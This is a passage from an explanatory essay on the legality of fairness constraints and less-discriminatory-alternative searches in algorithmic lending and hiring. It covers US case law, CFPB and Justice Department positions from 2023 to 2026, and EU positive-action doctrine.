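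Bent nevertheless hopes to save the practice, and considers *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) the most promising defence. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed a private employer's affirmative action plan for jobs that had traditionally excluded black workers. Such a plan must address a manifest imbalance and must not unnecessarily harm other employees. But the 1991 ban on adjusting employment test scores makes no exception for affirmative action, so an employer would also have to show that its algorithm was not an "employment related test". Kim thinks this may be possible if the algorithm analyses résumés and similar records instead of scoring answers to set questions.

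Lohaus and colleagues begin with the model's behaviour. They built their two-headed network to infer each person's sex and change the score accordingly, which they regard as disparate treatment by design. They then argue that networks trained with a fairness penalty make much the same decisions, so the law should treat both the same way. Courts often have to infer intent from behaviour, because people who discriminate rarely admit it. In *Troupe v. May Department Stores* (1994), a federal appeals court accepted that a plaintiff can rely on evidence that similar employees outside the protected group received systematically better treatment. Lohaus and colleagues argue that two people with the same score from an unconstrained model are similar in this sense, and that the fair network treats them differently because of their apparent sex.

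They also cite *Hunt v. Cromartie* (1999), about a North Carolina voting district, as a case in which plaintiffs showed that location had served as a proxy for race. This overstates the result. The Supreme Court sent the dispute back for trial, and in 2001 it ruled for the state because the evidence could not separate race from party loyalty. The case still shows how hard it can be to prove why somebody drew a district line where they did. The purpose of a fairness constraint is easier to prove because it is written into the code.

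Lohaus and colleagues' argument depends on the unconstrained score being a good measure of who is similar, and they acknowledge that it may not be. In the loan officer example, the unconstrained model learned to approve middling applicants in the north and reject those in the south because the officers had discriminated. Two such applicants, one from each region, would get different scores even if their credit records were identical. A lender that corrected those scores could reasonably reply that it had stopped treating similar people differently. That reply would not help a lender whose labels record actual repayment.

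Lohaus and colleagues do not think every fairness constraint is disparate treatment. In *Ricci*, the Court showed no concern about the use of race to check whether the exam worked equally well for every group. They infer from this that constraints on error rates may be safer than demographic parity. They want Congress to remove the doubt by expressly allowing fair machine learning methods.

Governments face an additional problem because the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause applies to them directly. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) warn that courts will probably treat many fairness methods as affirmative action, and that cases on university admissions bar fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. They propose that an agency measure how much of a disparity its own past discrimination caused and correct for that amount. Kim considers this route very narrow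 because few agencies will volunteer evidence that could get them sued, and statistical gaps alone do not prove that a government discriminated.

### Whether blindness is the right test

Lipton and colleagues reject this framing of the question. They would rather a decision maker use the attribute openly than rely on a model that reconstructs it from other features.

Kim gives a legal version of this view, partly following Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Suppose unstable housing predicts reoffending well for white defendants but much less well for black ones. A model without race as an input has to give housing the same weight for everyone, so it will overstate the risk of some black defendants. Including race would correct the prediction without aiming at any particular share of releases. Kim argues that this should be lawful, and that the purpose and effect of using race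 matter more than the stage at which a designer uses it.

This is persuasive as policy, and it explains why the training-time defence and the inferred-membership objection can both seem right, because the defence is about the model's inputs and the objection is about its behaviour. But a lender or employer cannot currently rely on it. The ban on group-specific cutoffs in employment tests has no exception for accuracy, and since 2023 the Supreme Court has become more hostile to any explicit use of race.

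### What the courts have decided since 2023

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) held that the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. The decision applies to public bodies under the Constitution and, under Title VI, to private organisations that receive federal money. It does not directly govern a private lender without federal funding, though a court could borrow its reasoning. Both universities had considered each applicant's race, so the Court did not need to decide when a neutral rule becomes a racial one. However, it warned universities against using application essays to restore the system it had struck down.

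Two cases about selective public schools more closely resemble group-blind training. In 2020 Thomas Jefferson High School, in Virginia, abolished its entrance exam and reserved places for the best students at each public middle school. Evaluators did not know applicants' names or race. The share of offers going to Asian American students fell from 73% to 54%, and a group of parents sued, arguing that the school board had wanted this result. A federal appeals court ruled for the board in 2023. It found no intent to discriminate and noted that Asian Americans still received a larger share of offers than their share of applications.

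Boston went further and, for one year, filled most places at its three exam schools by ranking students on their grades within each zip code, starting with the poorest areas. White students' share of places fell from 40% to 31%. Another appeals court upheld the plan, partly because white and Asian students still received a larger share of places than their share of the city's school-age population.

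The Supreme Court declined to hear the two cases, one in February 2024 and the other in December, with Justices Alito and Thomas dissenting both times. Alito objected that the appeals courts' reasoning would let a government intentionally discriminate against a group as long as the group remained successful. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so the two appeals court decisions bind only the federal courts in their regions. In September 2024 a third appeals court, in New York, disagreed on the central point. It held that if officials intended to discriminate, harm to individual Asian American students was enough, even if their group did well overall.

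This disagreement matters a great deal for demographic parity. A parity constraint gives both groups the same approval rate, so group A could not show that it did worse than anyone else. Under the reasoning in the Virginia and Boston cases, the middling northerner might lose for that reason alone. In New York, the same person could go on to argue about the lender's intent. (These cases concern public bodies, but the question would be similar under the statutes that bind companies.)

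The usual rule on intent comes from a 1979 case about preferences for military veterans. Officials discriminate if they choose a policy because of its effect on a group, but not if they merely know about the effect. Virginia and Boston could say they wanted students from more schools, neighbourhoods and income levels. A lender with a parity constraint would find it harder to give a reason other than race, because its algorithm gives weight to postcode only to the extent that this narrows the gap between the groups' approval rates. The school cases therefore support choosing a neutral rule that has its own justification more than they support tuning a rule until a racial gap disappears.

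White and male plaintiffs also no longer have to meet the higher standard of proof that some courts had imposed. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a unanimous Supreme Court held that Title VII sets the same standard for members of majority groups as for everyone else.

### What federal agencies say about proxies

The CFPB's 2026 rule removed the effects test and rewrote official comment 6(a)-2, on the use of information in credit decisions. Under the new comment, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not forbid neutral practices, but lenders may not use neutral criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics" if they designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of those characteristics.

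The word "advantaging" makes this a problem for fairness constraints. Under the best blind rule, the lender gives weight to postcode, a proxy for group, in order to approve more of group B. A regulator could say that this meets both conditions. The lender could answer that it wanted to treat the groups equally, not to advantage anybody, and that no individual's group affected the decision. It could also cite another comment, which the Bureau kept, that credit scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment. But that comment was written with ordinary scoring systems in mind, and it also forbids using any protected trait except age as a variable.

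Several lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using proxy analysis, such as BISG, to check whether they were complying with the law. They pointed out that other federal and state laws still require them to consider the effects of their policies. The CFPB declined, but it did not ban proxy analysis either. It replied that guidance on compliance with the Act would be too detailed for a regulation, and that it had neither the authority nor the expertise to advise on other laws.

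The Bureau's explanation of the rule weighs more heavily against training with group labels than the rule itself does. It describes balancing outcomes by race as the conduct that the Equal Protection Clause forbids, and a lender that trains for parity does something close to that. But the explanation is an agency's opinion about why it acted. A court would start with the statute, and the Bureau accepts that courts have the final say on what a statute means.

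Lenders that already hold data on race might not be allowed to train models on it. The regulation bars a lender from evaluating creditworthiness with information that it was allowed to collect only to test its own compliance. It is unclear whether training a model counts as evaluating creditworthiness, but a cautious lender would keep this information away from the people who build its models.

The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) takes an even broader view. Attorney General Pam Bondi sent this memorandum to all federal agencies in July 2025. It treats a neutral criterion as suspect if an organisation selects it either because it correlates with a protected trait or with intent to advantage or disadvantage people. One example is recruiting in particular areas mainly because of their racial make-up. The department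 also tells organisations to stop using policies designed to influence demographic representation, even by neutral means.

Taken literally, this would rule out most training for demographic parity. But the memorandum is non-binding, as Debevoise's *Key Takeaways* (2025) notes, and the department itself describes its best practices as suggestions. It has practical force because organisations that ignore it risk losing federal funding, as Flath, Schwartz and Van Gelder (2025) warn in *Attorney General Issues Memorandum on Unlawful Discrimination for Recipients of Federal Funds*.

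The advice is also hard to follow without group data. The Department of Justice wants organisations to evaluate neutral criteria rigorously, before using them, to see whether they are proxies for race or sex. Doing that for a model with hundreds of inputs requires knowing or estimating people's race and sex. Some use of group labels during development must therefore be acceptable even to the department. The dispute is about what developers may do with the results.

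Courts have yet to test the CFPB's position, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that they may not agree with it. The first of two lawsuits against the rule began in May 2026 in Washington, D.C. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule, so it took effect in July, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Two of the plaintiffs, the companies BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test their models for discrimination and look for fairer ones.

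### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

That search is the main alternative to a fairness constraint. A lender trains many group-blind models on the same data, varying the features, the settings or the random starting point. It discards those that predict noticeably worse than its current model. It then uses group labels, or estimates of them, to measure the approval gap in each remaining model and adopts one with a smaller gap. This works because many different models can predict about equally well, as Kim observes.

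The legal reason to search for alternative models is the last step of a disparate impact claim, which concerns alternatives with less impact. The old version of comment 6(a)-2 applied a similar test to lending. In January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, the CFPB reported that its examiners had used open-source software to find possible alternatives to some lenders' credit scoring models. The Bureau has now deleted the old comment, but Title VII, the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still give companies a reason to search.

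The best-known public example is Upstart, an online lender whose model considers applicants' education. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, estimated that a graduate of Howard, a historically black university, would pay about \$3,500 more on a five-year loan of \$30,000 than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its lending. In four reports published between 2021 and 2024, the firm found lower approval rates for black applicants and looked for models that would reduce the difference. The two sides could not agree on how much predictive performance Upstart should have to give up.

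The lending example shows why this question is hard to settle. Suppose an alternative model refuses 50 middling northern applicants whom the original rule approved and lends to 50 weak southern applicants instead. The approval gap falls from 30 points to 23. Borrowers repay 980 loans instead of 990, and accuracy falls from 70.5% to 69.5%.

Whether that counts as similar accuracy depends on how the models are compared. If the lender tests each model on 2,000 people, the standard error of its accuracy is about one point, which is at least as large as the difference between the models. But the models agree about 1,900 of those people. If the lender compares the models only on the other 100, the standard error of the difference is about half a point, and the original model looks better. An advocate could choose the first comparison and the lender the second, and neither would be making an arithmetic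 error.

Picking the best of many models adds another source of error. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of a measured 30-point gap is about two points. If a lender tested 100 models that all had a true gap of 30 points, each on a different sample, the lowest measured gap would typically be about 25 points. Testing all the models on the same people reduces the problem because much of the sampling error is then the same for all of them. The lender should still check the chosen model on new data.

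Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), argue that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative will work unless there are fresh data to test it on. Without such data, overfitting is a danger, because with hindsight someone can often build a model that looks both fairer and more accurate on old cases. They conclude that the law has to rely on what it is reasonable to expect of a company. They also find mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a company can search for such alternatives, but consider these limits too weak to be a general excuse for not searching.

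Any legal advantage of a search over a fairness constraint is less clear than its supporters sometimes suggest, because the two can be mathematically the same. Zafar and colleagues' second method looks for the smallest disparity within a limit on lost accuracy, as the lender does when it chooses from a list, but it searches a much larger set of models. The distinction is even less clear for some commercial tools, which use group labels to generate the candidates as well as to compare them.

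Choosing among candidate models leaves different evidence from training with a fairness constraint, though. If developers created every candidate without group labels, each one has an explanation that does not involve race, such as a different set of financial variables. An employer can also say that it was looking for the kind of alternative that Title VII directs it to adopt. A fairness constraint with a strict parity target has neither advantage. Kim's guides support the same distinction, since a developer who chooses between sound models can give more reasons for the choice than a developer who tells an algorithm to remove a gap.

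A hostile regulator might still object, because the lender picks the model for its effect on racial groups, and the Justice Department's memorandum warns against designing neutral policies to influence demographic representation. The risk is probably lowest when the new model predicts at least as well as the old one, because the lender then has a sufficient business reason to adopt it. If the lender accepts lower accuracy to narrow the gap, it can't explain its choice without citing the racial effect, and its approach then differs from a fairness constraint only in degree.

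### Positive action in the European Union

Lohaus and colleagues note that EU law gives people more latitude to correct indirect discrimination. The race equality directive allows member states to keep or adopt measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin, and the EU treaties similarly allow measures for the less represented sex at work. EU lawyers call this positive action. Some countries extend the permission to companies. Germany's equal treatment act, for example, allows private employers to treat people differently to reduce an existing disadvantage, if the measure is suitable and proportionate.

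The Court of Justice has nevertheless set limits, mostly in cases about jobs for women. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in fields where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider whether reasons specific to an individual man justified choosing him instead. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could favour a woman over a better-qualified man.

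Group thresholds would often fail these tests because they automatically favor people with lower scores and leave no room for individual assessment. A blind constraint is harder to classify. It does not refer to anyone's sex or ethnicity, but in the lending example it favors weak southern applicants over middling northern ones, also without considering their individual circumstances.

Using a neighbourhood as a proxy can still be direct discrimination in the EU. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, saying that residents tampered with them. The Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents, even though the measure also affected residents who were not Roma. By the same reasoning, a rejected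 northerner could argue that the lender penalised the north because most applicants there belong to group A.

The lender could rely on positive action as a defence, an option that US federal agencies are trying to eliminate. The lender would need a national law that allowed the measure, evidence of a disadvantage to correct and a constraint no stronger than the disadvantage justified. The AI Act's exception for correcting bias would not meet any of these requirements, because it permits companies to process sensitive data but does not cover which outcomes they may aim for.
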